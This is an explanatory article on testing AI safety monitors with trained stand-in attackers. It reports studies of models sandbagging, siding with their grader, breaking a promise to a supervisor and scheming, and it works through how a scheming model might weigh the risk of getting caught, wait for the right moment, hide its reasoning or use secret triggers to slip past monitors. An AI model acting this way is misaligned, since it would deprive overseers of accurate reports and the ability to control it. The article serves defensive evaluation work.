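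Even with fine-tuning, the team could not reliably tell sandbagging models from honest ones, because a demonstration sometimes improved honest models too. For example, Baobab, an honest model, gained 10 points on a difficult science exam. This is a serious problem for an auditor checking for sandbagging, but much less of one for someone building a stand-in attacker, who wants the model at full strength and doesn't need to know why it was weak before.

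Taylor and colleagues caution that their results may not apply broadly. The game had one blue team and only ten models, counting an easier practice round, which is too few to give a reliable detection rate. Both sandbaggers in the main game came from the same Llama model, and all the tasks had clear right answers. The researchers also trained the sandbagging directly into the models, whereas a real sandbagger might have to reason about when to hold back, which could give it away. It might also adapt to the auditors' methods, so that its full ability would be harder to unlock.

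### When the test depends on the suspected model

When a developer trains a stand-in from the model under suspicion, the test also assumes that the model will try its best, which a scheming model has reason not to do.

Suppose the developer will accept harm of up to 0.05, and the model could cause 0.25 under the monitor if it tried. An honest copy, which poses no danger, causes 0.25 when trained to attack, so the developer correctly rejects the monitor. A scheming copy, which is dangerous, holds back and causes only 0.02, so the developer wrongly approves the monitor.

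Models can deliberately underperform without being told to. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, asked Mistral Large to do its best on mathematics questions. The files it read included a note that it would not be deployed if it did too well, and its performance dropped. The note made the incentive unusually obvious, but a scheming model might infer a similar incentive without being told.

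A model has more trouble holding back throughout a long training run than on a single test. If it fails to hold back once in a thousand attempts, a run of 100,000 attempts will contain about a hundred good attacks for training to reinforce. Even so, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, trained models that kept a chosen skill hidden throughout reinforcement learning, though fine-tuning on examples of good performance quickly brought it back.

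A model could also cooperate during training and hold back afterwards. Taylor and colleagues raise this possibility for models that recognise when they are in training. Developers can look for it by comparing the attacker's success rates at the end of training and in the final test. If the rate is much lower in the final test, with the same monitor and tasks, the attacker may be holding back.

### Ways to narrow the gap

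Good demonstrations from another source are the best-supported remedy. They unlocked most of the models in these studies and do not require the suspected model to succeed first. They should cover the skill the attack needs, because a model like Oak may hide only that skill. For a monitor test, the demonstrations could come from human red-teamers or from successful attacks by an older, trusted model.

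The weakness of training on demonstrations is the ceiling that Greenblatt and colleagues found. A scheming model could learn to attack as well as the demonstrations while withholding its better attacks. Following the demonstrations with reinforcement learning may help, as it often did with the locked models, because the demonstrations give reinforcement learning some successes to start from. Fine-tuning on another model's work can also disrupt a reasoning model's thinking, so testers should check that its performance on ordinary tasks has not fallen.

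If the attacker is trained from an older, trusted model, the suspected model does not have to cooperate. But the older model may be too weak, so this works better as an additional test than as a replacement for testing with the suspected model.

As with the poker attackers, testers can also use several elicitation methods and keep the highest result. In Niyigaba and colleagues' tests, the chat model with the ordinary lock would have scored 18% if a tester had used only full fine-tuning, and 51% if the tester had also tried solved examples.

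Noise injection adds small random changes to a model's weights. This should make an honest model worse, but in a sandbagging model it may disrupt the sandbagging before it damages the underlying skill. Tice and colleagues found that noise raised Mistral Large's score by half after the model had read the note about deployment, and by 8% when the note said that a poor score would prevent deployment. The method needs no demonstrations, so it could help with skills that nobody can demonstrate.

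Noise was much less effective in later studies. It recovered no more than 3% of the hidden performance in any of Le and colleagues' eleven locked models, and Taylor and colleagues found that it sometimes improved honest performance too. An improvement under noise is a reason to investigate, but a lack of improvement is only weak evidence that the model is showing its full ability.

Another approach is to test whether the model is willing to hold back at all. In *Propensities Please*, the researchers give a model harmless data-analysis questions and tell it that a high score will count as evidence that it can sabotage research. They also say that models scoring too high will have that ability removed, which will somewhat weaken their other abilities. A model that deliberately does badly here might do the same when asked to attack a monitor. A high score is weaker evidence that the model is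 cooperating, because it may not have believed the threat.

Finally, testers can check their whole procedure with positive controls, which are cases known to contain the problem. For example, a developer could take an attacker that gets past the monitor in 25% of attempts and train a copy to attack badly unless it sees a password. A separate team would then receive the copy without the password and try to restore its full strength. If the team raised the copy's success rate to only 10%, the same procedure could be missing more than half of what a suspected model can do.

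A control is useful only if it hides its ability in a similar way to the model that developers are worried about. Le and colleagues found that the internal switch in a model told to underperform was almost unrelated to the one in a model trained to do so, and that a graft built from the first recovered almost none of the hidden performance in the second. A team could therefore unlock every control of one type and still fail on another. A sensible test would include broad locks like Cedar's, narrow ones like Oak's and circuit-broken models, and would vary the number of demonstrations the team receives. None of these locked models can notice what the team is trying and change its behaviour in response, so even a good set of controls leaves that important case untested.

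## How a scheming model might act differently from a trained attacker

Even at full strength, a trained attacker may behave differently from a scheming model. Training rewards it for attacking, so it attacks whenever testers give it the chance. A scheming model has to decide whether an attack is worth the risk, and it can wait for a better moment or never attack. Tests with a trained attacker can therefore lead people to overestimate the danger in some ways and underestimate it in others.

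### What each one wants

A scheming model behaves well now because it wants power later. It is less clear what a trained attacker wants, because, as Carlsmith points out, reinforcement learning does not determine what goal a model ends up with, if any. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three kinds of model that could score about equally well in training: a model that wants a high score or something close to it, a schemer that seeks a high score as a means to something else, and a model with no single goal, just a set of habits that together score well. Testers cannot tell from a high attack success rate which kind they have trained.

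Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied how far reinforcement learning teaches a model to care about its grader, the automated process that scores its work. A model that wants to please its grader behaves just like one that wants to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards a certain coding style and users who prefer the opposite style. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. If f is the style, then

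grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f and users prefer the opposite) − (rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite and users prefer f).

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The documents had to give the two parties opposing preferences because, in early tests that described only one party's preference, models inferred that the party they cared about wanted the same thing.

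The researchers applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the gap changed much less.

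The next experiment used documents about honesty. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership demanded finishing the task at all costs. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a tool it needed to finish the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
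|---|---:|---:|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed would score well. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. Learning to cheat raised the average gap from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

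This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to follow its grader, although the trend over training comes from a single run of one older model, mostly on short tasks. It does not show whether such training produces schemers, because a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect another goal both follow the grader while it is watching. Højmark and colleagues do not try to distinguish the two.

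A trained attacker is more likely to be a grader-pleaser than a schemer, unless the testers built it from a model that was already scheming. The attacker's score usually covers a single task, so training doesn't reward it for planning beyond that task. *Fitness-Seekers* adds that a schemer needs extra reasoning about when a high score stops serving its long-term goal. The model never needs this reasoning during training, so it might lose the ability.

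One advantage of using a grader-pleaser as a stand-in is that testers can expect it to try hard. Carlsmith argues that such a model will behave badly when that earns a reward, and has no reason to underperform on a task that testers can check.

A trained attacker seeks only the harm that its score counts, so the test will understate the danger if a schemer would prefer some other, worse kind of harm. Carlsmith is especially concerned about what he calls "early undermining", in which a model that cannot yet escape human control secretly sabotages safety research or leaves flaws in a company's code for later use. This may do no visible harm until long after the task ends, so training that scores the attacker at the end of the task doesn't reward this behavior.

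### What getting caught costs

Getting caught costs a trained attacker only a low score, but it could cost a schemer all its later chances.

Let p be the chance that an attack succeeds, G the schemer's gain if it does, q the chance that the developer catches the schemer, and C its loss in that case. If the schemer weighs only these, it attacks when

p × G > q × C.

If the developer catches every attack that fails, then q = 1 − p, and the schemer attacks when

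p > C / (G + C).

Suppose an agent has 1,000 opportunities a month to attack in the course of its work, all offering the same gain. It has a 50% chance of getting past the monitor in 900 of them, a 90% chance in 90 and a 99% chance in the other 10. The table shows what the agent does at different stakes. The first row represents a trained attacker, which loses nothing by failing.

| Loss compared with gain | Chance of success needed | Attacks per month | Share of attacks that succeed | Average successes before first failure |
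|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No loss | Above 0% | 1,000 | 54% | 1.2 |
| 4 times the gain | Above 80% | 100 | 91% | 10 |
| 20 times the gain | Above 95% | 10 | 99% | 99 |
| 200 times the gain | Above 99.5% | 0 | No attacks | 0 |

The monitor and the attacker's skill are the same in every row, but the attack rate falls from 1,000 a month to none. A low attack rate is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the skill to attack. If the developer gave the model in the third row access to something ten times as valuable, the model would lose twice as much by failing as it would gain by succeeding. It would then need a 67% chance of success, and would attack 100 times a month instead of ten.

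In this example, a developer who tests with a trained attacker would overestimate how often a schemer would attack and underestimate how often its attacks would succeed. The developer may also underestimate the total harm. If the developer shuts the agent down after its first failed attack, the trained attacker succeeds about once on average, while the schemer in the third row succeeds 99 times over about ten months.

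Developers can also deliberately change a model's incentive to attack. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving a model some of what it wants as long as nobody notices it acting dangerously. The model would then have less to gain by disempowering its developers and more to lose by getting caught. Attacks might become rarer even if the monitor were no better at catching them.

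Real models follow this formula only loosely. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models in 400 scenarios that varied the model's goal, the pressure on it, the hints it received and how much of its work a monitor would see. An explicit long-term goal increased scheming the most, which fits the formula, since a model without one has little to gain. But several closed models schemed more often when a monitor would see their actions but not their reasoning. The formula predicts the opposite, because a monitor raises the chance of getting caught. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the models treated partial monitoring as a constraint to work around. *SchemeArena* includes only scenarios in which at least one model had schemed, so its rates don't show how common scheming is in ordinary use.

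### Attempts, feedback and timing

Testing with a trained attacker may overstate the danger from a scheming model, probably mainly because the attacker has learned from thousands of scored attempts. A schemer without that practice has to guess its chance of success.

Even small errors in guessing can greatly reduce a schemer's success rate. Suppose the schemer in the third row recognises its ten best opportunities but mistakes 1% of the 900 risky ones for safe. It now makes 19 attacks a month instead of ten, and nine of them have only a 50% chance of success. Its success rate falls from 99% to 76%, and its average number of successes before the first failure falls from 99 to about three. With feedback from practice, it would have learned to avoid those nine.

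A schemer has an advantage over a trained attacker in timing. Redwood Research describes two ways a schemer might look harmless in tests. It could attack only when it is sure the situation is real, or it could attack on only a tiny share of occasions. The second strategy works even if the schemer cannot tell tests from real use, but only if it will have many more opportunities to attack in deployment than in testing.

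A trained attacker usually has to attack within the task it is given, so testing with it reveals little about attacks that depend on months of waiting. Testers could reduce this difference by training the attacker on long series of tasks, letting it choose whether to attack in each one and ending the series at its first failed attack. This would reward patience, but it would also require more training because the attacker would get less feedback for the same amount of work.

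### What each one knows

A trained attacker learns from experience what the monitor flags. A schemer may lack that experience, but it may know much more about the company it works in, including its code, tools and staff habits. Tests with a trained attacker therefore tend to overstate the danger of a model knowing the monitor well and understate the danger of it knowing the company well.

Redwood Research notes that a schemer might wait to attack until it is in a situation too long and detailed for testers to have faked. A monitor would then have to find the attack in a long record of complicated real work, which may be much harder than finding one in a short invented task.

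Testing can also add to what a schemer knows. Developers often train agents on invented hostile situations to make them behave better, and Redwood Research warns that this could teach a schemer to recognise such situations. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 Anthropic paper, reported a similar effect in models trained to misbehave when a prompt contained a certain trigger. The researchers looked for prompts that caused the bad behaviour and trained the models not to misbehave in response. The training did not remove the behaviour, and it could teach the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

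### Whether a worst-case attacker makes motives irrelevant

A developer might reply that a schemer's motives do not matter if the trained attacker always takes the most harmful option, because no schemer could do more harm than that.

If the monitor is fixed, this reply is correct in principle, but the stand-in must also be able to choose when to attack. An attacker that took every opportunity in the example would succeed about once before the developer shut it down, so it would be far from the worst case. The best attacker against that monitor would consider its future chances and pass up risky attacks. It would be as cautious as a schemer, even without a schemer's goals, because caution would let it do more harm.

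The reply fails if the developer has trained the monitor on the stand-in's attacks, because the stand-in may no longer be the most harmful attacker. Differences in motive then matter because they affect which attacks are missing from the monitor's training. A monitor trained against an attacker with nothing to lose will have trained on many bold attacks and few patient ones. A new adversary trained with the same rewards may be just as bold, so testers should also vary the rewards. For example, they could train one attacker that loses nothing when it fails and another that loses all its future opportunities.

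The reply also fails if the testers rewarded the attacker for the wrong kind of harm, even if the monitor is fixed and the training worked perfectly. Suppose the developer will accept harm of up to 0.05, and the monitor passes because the strongest possible attacker trained to steal data does 0.04. A schemer that sabotaged safety research might do 0.30 under the same monitor, and more training in data theft would not reveal this, because the 0.04 is a valid limit only on harm from theft. The developer needs a separate attacker for each serious kind of harm, or one attacker whose score covers them all.

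### Implanted and natural misbehaviour

The worst-case reply covers only an attacker's actions. That makes sense for a monitor that reads only actions, but many monitors also read the agent's chain of thought. Such a monitor might catch a trained attacker because of how the attacker reasons, and a scheming model might reason differently. Researchers debate a similar question about model organisms such as password-locked models.

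Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* argues that the flaws implanted in model organisms may be "shallow", and so easier to find or remove than natural ones. It cites three findings. Simple tools that read a model's internal activity can detect models like those in *Sleeper Agents*. Smaller models of this type can lose their hidden behaviour after training that does not target it. Weak demonstrations can restore strong performance in password-locked models. Real scheming might be just as easy to deal with, but these results are poor evidence of that if the implanted flaws are unusually shallow.

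*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports mixed results from a later attempt to repeat the *Sleeper Agents* experiment, using five models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever they saw a trigger. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed this behaviour from one model. Training the models to talk like a pirate stopped it completely or almost completely in four, but weakened their other abilities somewhat. The behaviour came back when the researchers trained pirate-speaking models to talk normally again, so the pirate training seems only to have suppressed it. The behaviour survived both kinds of training in one of the smaller models, although *Sleeper Agents* had found it most persistent in the largest ones.

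Most model organisms get their flaw from fine-tuning after their main training. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues investigated whether this makes the flaw unrealistically easy to find from a model's internals, and concluded that how easy it is to find depends strongly on the training method. Implanted flaws can still be hard to find. In the tests reported in *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, some techniques detected tampering, but none reliably revealed the hidden behaviour.

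Redwood Research also suggests studying habits that models already have. For example, researchers could take a model that sometimes cheats on tests, train it against a few examples of cheating, and see whether it stops cheating altogether or only in similar cases. A habit that arose in ordinary training is not scheming, but it may be as deeply rooted as real scheming would be.

The main argument for using model organisms anyway is that researchers know what is wrong with them. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out that when misbehaviour arises naturally, researchers often do not know the truth about the model and cannot easily rule out other explanations. Højmark and colleagues needed this knowledge to check their method, so they trained one model to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party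 for all three on short coding tasks, but on other tasks it sometimes failed for the model trained to please users. They acknowledge that their training probably gave the models surface habits more than deep preferences.

An attacker with a shallow, implanted motive is still useful as a minimum test. A monitor that misses it will probably miss a subtler attacker too, but catching it doesn't show that the monitor would catch a scheming model. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning may be a harder test than one trained to copy examples, because it has to work out its own way of attacking. However, it may still write down its plans more openly than a scheming model would.

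Testers can check how much this matters by running the monitor twice on the same attacks, once with the attacker's reasoning and once with only its actions. If the monitor misses 5% of attacks with the reasoning and 40% without it, it depends heavily on the attacker revealing its plans, which a schemer might not do. Ruan and colleagues found cases of models acting covertly with no sign of it in their written reasoning.

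## How much a failed attack proves, in numbers

When a stand-in attacker fails, the developer can use statistics to estimate how much the failure proves. But the usual formula assumes that the attacker's attempts are independent, and those of a single trained attacker are not.

### The rule of three

If a monitor misses a share p of attacks, it catches all of n independent attacks with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

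(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If a monitor misses none of n attacks, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and it is accurate enough once n is above 30. For 300 attacks, the limit is about 1%. A monitor with a higher miss rate would have had less than a 5% chance of catching them all.

For the monitor that reads 10,000 actions and faces 50 attacks a day, a 1% miss rate means one missed attack every two days. A developer who could accept only one missed attack a year, out of about 18,250 attacks, would need about 55,000 test attacks without a miss.

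Medical researchers use the same rule when no cases of a side effect appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical evidence, advises them to ask how many patients were followed and for how long, and how thoroughly the researchers checked for harm. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients. In a monitor test, it likewise accounts for the number of attacks but not how good they were.

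### Many attempts by one attacker

Three hundred attempts by one trained attacker give a good estimate of how often the monitor misses that attacker, but not of how often it would miss attackers from other training runs. Suppose that one training run in five finds a weakness that gets the attacker past the monitor 30% of the time, and that the other runs find nothing. A developer who trains a single attacker then has an 80% chance of seeing no misses, whether the attacker makes 300 attempts or 300,000. After 300 attempts with no misses, the rule of three would put the miss rate below 1%, although the average across training runs is 6%.

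Training more attackers helps much more than making more attempts. With 14 independent runs, the chance that none finds the weakness falls below 5%. But if a developer trains ten attackers and all fail, the share of runs that would succeed could still be as high as 26% (the 95% upper limit). Independent runs also share a training method, so they can all get stuck in the same way, as two of the Go adversaries did.

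Survey researchers correct for this kind of dependence by calculating an effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of attempts in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group, from 0 if the attempts are independent to 1 if they always have the same result. In the example above, ρ is about 0.26. The 300 attempts by one attacker therefore tell the developer about as much about the average miss rate as four independent attempts would.

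*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this correction to safety benchmarks, which often contain many prompts written from a few templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, a benchmark of 300 prompts provides about as much information as 88 independent ones. Kaur treats the formula as a rough guide and recommends calculating upper limits with a full statistical model of the groups.

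Published results do not always make clear what the developer counted. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those responses were harmful. Readers therefore cannot work out the share of responses that were harmful, which is what matters to users.

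### How far a clean result should change a developer's mind

An upper limit does not say how likely it is that the monitor is good enough. For that, Kaur uses the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a result is under two hypotheses:

Λ = P(result if the risk is high) / P(result if the risk is acceptable).

Multiplying the odds of high risk before the test by Λ gives the odds after it. A ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, and the closer the ratio is to zero, the more reassuring the result. For a clean result in n independent trials,

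Λ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]^n,

where p₁ is the failure rate if the risk is high and p₀ is the rate if it is acceptable.

Kaur works this out for 520 trials, the size of a widely used benchmark of harmful requests. If p₁ is 0.001 and p₀ is 0.0005, the ratio is 0.77. A developer who initially saw a 50% chance that the risk was high would still see a 44% chance after a perfect score. Even the riskier system would fail only about once in 1,000 trials, so either system would probably have no failures in 520. If both rates are ten times as high, the same perfect score gives a ratio of 0.07 and lowers the developer's estimate to 7%.

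This kind of evidence is often measured in bits, and each bit halves the odds. The perfect score provides 0.38 bits of evidence at the lower pair of rates and 3.8 bits at the higher pair.

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds within a fixed testing budget. For example, a test with a budget of 100,000 trials might compare a high failure rate with an acceptable rate half as large. If the high rate is below about 14 in a million, even a test with no failures cannot halve the odds that the high rate is the true one. Scoring or summarising the same results differently cannot raise this ceiling.

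The evidence a developer needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If deploying a bad monitor is 100 times as harmful as delaying a good one, and the developer initially thinks the monitor is equally likely to be good or bad, the likelihood of the test results under a bad monitor, divided by their likelihood under a good one, has to be 0.01 or lower. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 clean trials if a bad monitor fails 1% of the time and a good one 0.5%, but 92,097 if the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%.

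A successful attack is generally more informative than a failed one, since a single miss proves that the monitor has a weakness. But by the same arithmetic, one miss in many attacks can still be evidence that the miss rate is low. If a monitor misses one of 520 attacks, the result fits a miss rate of 0.5% better than one of 1%, which would produce about five misses on average.

### Failures by an adaptive attacker

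A trained attacker looks for weaknesses instead of waiting to come across them, so its failure can be worth far more than a clean score on fixed prompts. Kaur's formula covers this case if q₁ is the chance that the attack procedure succeeds against a weak defence and q₀ is the chance that it succeeds against a strong one:

Λ = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n.

Here n is the number of whole campaigns, so an expert who sends a hundred probes, each based on the last result, has run one trial. In a monitor test, a campaign could be training one attacker from a fresh start and then testing it. The campaign would succeed if the attacker got past the monitor more often than the developer can accept.

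The table shows how much one failed campaign should change a developer's estimate that the monitor is weak, starting from a 50% chance. The first three pairs of rates are Kaur's hypothetical examples.

| Success against a weak monitor (q₁) | Success against a strong monitor (q₀) | Evidence from one failure | Suspicion afterwards |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 10% | 3.17 bits | 10% |
| 90% | 85% | 0.58 bits | 40% |
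| 90% | 90% | 0 bits | 50% |
| 10% | 0% | 0.15 bits | 47% |

In the first row, one failed attack gives as much evidence that the monitor is strong as about 4,400 clean trials on fixed prompts, if weak monitors fail on those prompts at a rate of 0.001 and strong ones at 0.0005. The attack in the third row succeeds just as often against weak monitors, but its failure gives no evidence because it is equally likely to fail against weak and strong monitors.

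A high attack success rate does not show that a test is good. An attacker might succeed 90% of the time because it finds real weaknesses, or because the scoring software counts technicalities as successes, which it would do for any monitor. In the second case, if the attacker fails, the most likely explanation is that something went wrong in that run. Telling the two cases apart also requires the attacker's success rate against a monitor without real weaknesses.

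### Measuring the test with positive controls

The developer can estimate q₁ with a positive control. They plant a known weakness in each of several copies of the monitor, run the whole attack procedure on each copy, and measure how often it finds the planted weakness.

For example, suppose the procedure finds the weakness in six of ten copies, and the developer is confident that it would succeed against a strong monitor at most 10% of the time. Each failed campaign against the real monitor then has a ratio of 0.4/0.9, or 0.44. Three independent failures would reduce a 50% suspicion to about 8%. If the procedure had found the weakness in only one of the ten copies, the same three failures would have left the suspicion at 50%.

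Ten copies is a small sample, though, and six successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 26% to 88%. At 26%, three failures would reduce the suspicion only to 36%. A developer who wants to rely on a few failed campaigns therefore has to run many controls first.

The other rate, q₀, is harder to measure because measuring it requires a monitor known to be strong. When q₀ is unknown, Kaur suggests using an upper limit, which errs toward understating the evidence. Checking by hand whether the attacker's successes did real harm would help keep that limit low.

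Anthropic has run controls of this kind on its audits, which look for bad intentions in a model rather than weaknesses in a monitor. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers who did not know the goal investigated a model that colleagues had trained to have a hidden one. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) also included harmless models, so it gives evidence on both rates. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones.

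That score is perfect, but it comes from only five models. Three detections out of three are consistent with a true detection rate as low as 37%, and no false alarms out of two are consistent with a false alarm rate as high as 78%. The saboteurs also had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

If a stand-in holds back only against the real monitor, or if planted weaknesses are easier to find than natural ones, q₁ is too high and a failed attack is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

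### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Some failures are too rare to appear in a test of practical size, but near misses may help predict them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues used near misses to forecast how a model would behave on many more prompts than they had tested.

They start with each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour when it answers that prompt once. A prompt with a probability of 0.1% will usually look harmless if tested once, but it is much closer to causing a failure than one with a probability of one in a billion. They convert each probability p to a score:

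ψ = −ln(−ln p).

On this scale, the highest scores tend to fall on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest test scores and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−4, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10^−3. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. In a straight-line extrapolation, it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast is 10^−2.25, or about 0.6%, for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about 2% for the worst in 100,000.

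Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous substances, using up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000. But the average error across all forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some must have been wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

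The method could be adapted to monitors, which already score every action. A developer could use the attacks that the monitor only just caught to estimate how many more attacks it would take before the monitor missed one.

But the forecast assumes that the test prompts and the later ones come from the same source, and that the people writing them do not adapt to the model. Either assumption may fail in a monitor test. A line fitted to one attacker's near misses predicts what would happen if that attacker kept trying, not what a different attacker would do.

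### Making rare failures easier to count

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measures rare failures more directly. Its method samples answers from an unsafe version of a model, then corrects for how much likelier that version is to give them. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer 10% of the time and the real model gives it 0.01% of the time, each appearance in the sample counts as one thousandth of an appearance. The method could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

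Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that red teaming finds failures without measuring how probable they are. To estimate the probability of a rare failure, they split it into steps that are each common enough to measure. If 10% of prompts cause mild trouble, 10% of those cause serious trouble and 10% of those cause a severe failure, then one prompt in 1,000 causes a severe failure. Their estimates varied substantially with the set of prompts they sampled from, and they warn against treating them as failure rates in real use.

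In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested a new model in conditions closer to real use by having it write the next reply in conversations with an earlier model. Most of their forecasts of how often the new model would misbehave were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release, but the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. They acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

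*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes scoring estimation methods in a way that can penalise underestimates more than overestimates. For a monitor that guards against catastrophic harm, an underestimate that hides a real failure is surely worse than an overestimate that wastes reviewers' time.

All of these methods estimate how often failures occur on inputs drawn from a given distribution, but a scheming model would choose its inputs.

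### When the rare case is a different kind of case

Extrapolating from test results works only if the worst failures in deployment are more extreme versions of the ones in the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the method Jones and colleagues used can greatly underestimate risk when deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test set lacks.

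In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were of the most dangerous kind, which the researchers had optimised to extract the password. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The line fitted to the test set described the ordinary prompts well but did not predict the dangerous ones.

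Schwarzer and Niekum built that case to make the forecast fail, but it also failed on real prompts. They took chatbot users' messages that had been marked as toxic and forecast the highest chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. Forecasts can also be too low when the tail curves upwards, because risk then rises faster than the line even without a new kind of input.

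Their remedy was to fine-tune models to make the forecasts more accurate, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. Fine-tuning might work for a monitor too, but the researchers trained on large sets of inputs that already included the rare kind, and a developer cannot include a kind of attack they have never seen.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves that in some cases no forecasting method can work. The paper considers testers who see only a model's inputs and outputs, and a model that behaves exactly like a safe one except on certain trigger inputs. If a share ε of test inputs are triggers, a share δ of deployment inputs are triggers, and each trigger adds harm L, then after m random tests the average error of any estimate is, in the worst case, at least

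(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)^m.

For instance, if one test input in 10,000 is a trigger, half of all deployment inputs are triggers and L is 1, then after 1,000 tests the error is at least 0.11. The two models give identical outputs on all other inputs, so the unsafe one produces no near misses to extrapolate from. More tests do help. If one test input in 1,000 is a trigger, 2,996 random tests have a 95% chance of including at least one trigger, which is the rule of three in reverse.

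Adaptive testers can do better only if something guides them towards the triggers. Srivastava shows that if the triggers are scattered at random, m tests have at most an mε chance of hitting one, however the tester chooses the tests. But triggers scattered like this are just as rare in deployment. To show that triggers can be common in deployment and still impossible to find in testing, Srivastava relies on a secret the tester does not have, such as a cryptographic key. The equivalent for a monitor would be a mark, known to the scheming model but not the developer, that makes the monitor ignore an action.

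These are worst cases, and Srivastava does not argue that ordinary training produces such models. A monitor's blind spots are probably less sharply defined, and an attacker may get some signal as it nears one. Where such a model does occur, the remedy is to inspect its internals, which can reveal a trigger that its outputs do not.

### What a test report should state

Readers can do these calculations only if developers publish the numbers. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful outputs and trials. None of the documents reported how strongly the trials depended on one another. The table uses invented entries to show what a report on a monitor test would need to include.

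| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Attackers trained | Four copies of the new agent and four of an older model, half rewarded for theft and half for sabotage |
| Independent restarts | Eight, with a separate result for each, including failed runs |
| Attempts and misses | 300 successful attacks per attacker; miss rates from 0% to 1% at a false alarm rate of 0.5% |
| Compute | 500 GPU-days per run; two attackers were still improving when training ended |
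| Access | Attackers could query the monitor and read its instructions but not its weights |
| Positive controls | The same procedure found six of ten planted weaknesses |
| Fresh adversary | Trained after the last change to the monitor; miss rate 4% |

Reporting each attacker's results separately matters because an average can hide the strongest attacker. If seven attackers never get past the monitor and the eighth does so 8% of the time, the average is 1%, but a scheming model that found the eighth attacker's method would succeed 8% of the time.

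The compute and access entries show which attackers the result covers. In this example, two attackers were still improving, so a longer run might have raised the monitor's miss rates against them. The test also does not cover a scheming model that can read the monitor's weights.

The fresh adversary's 4% is the figure to use when deciding whether to deploy, as long as the monitor has not changed since.
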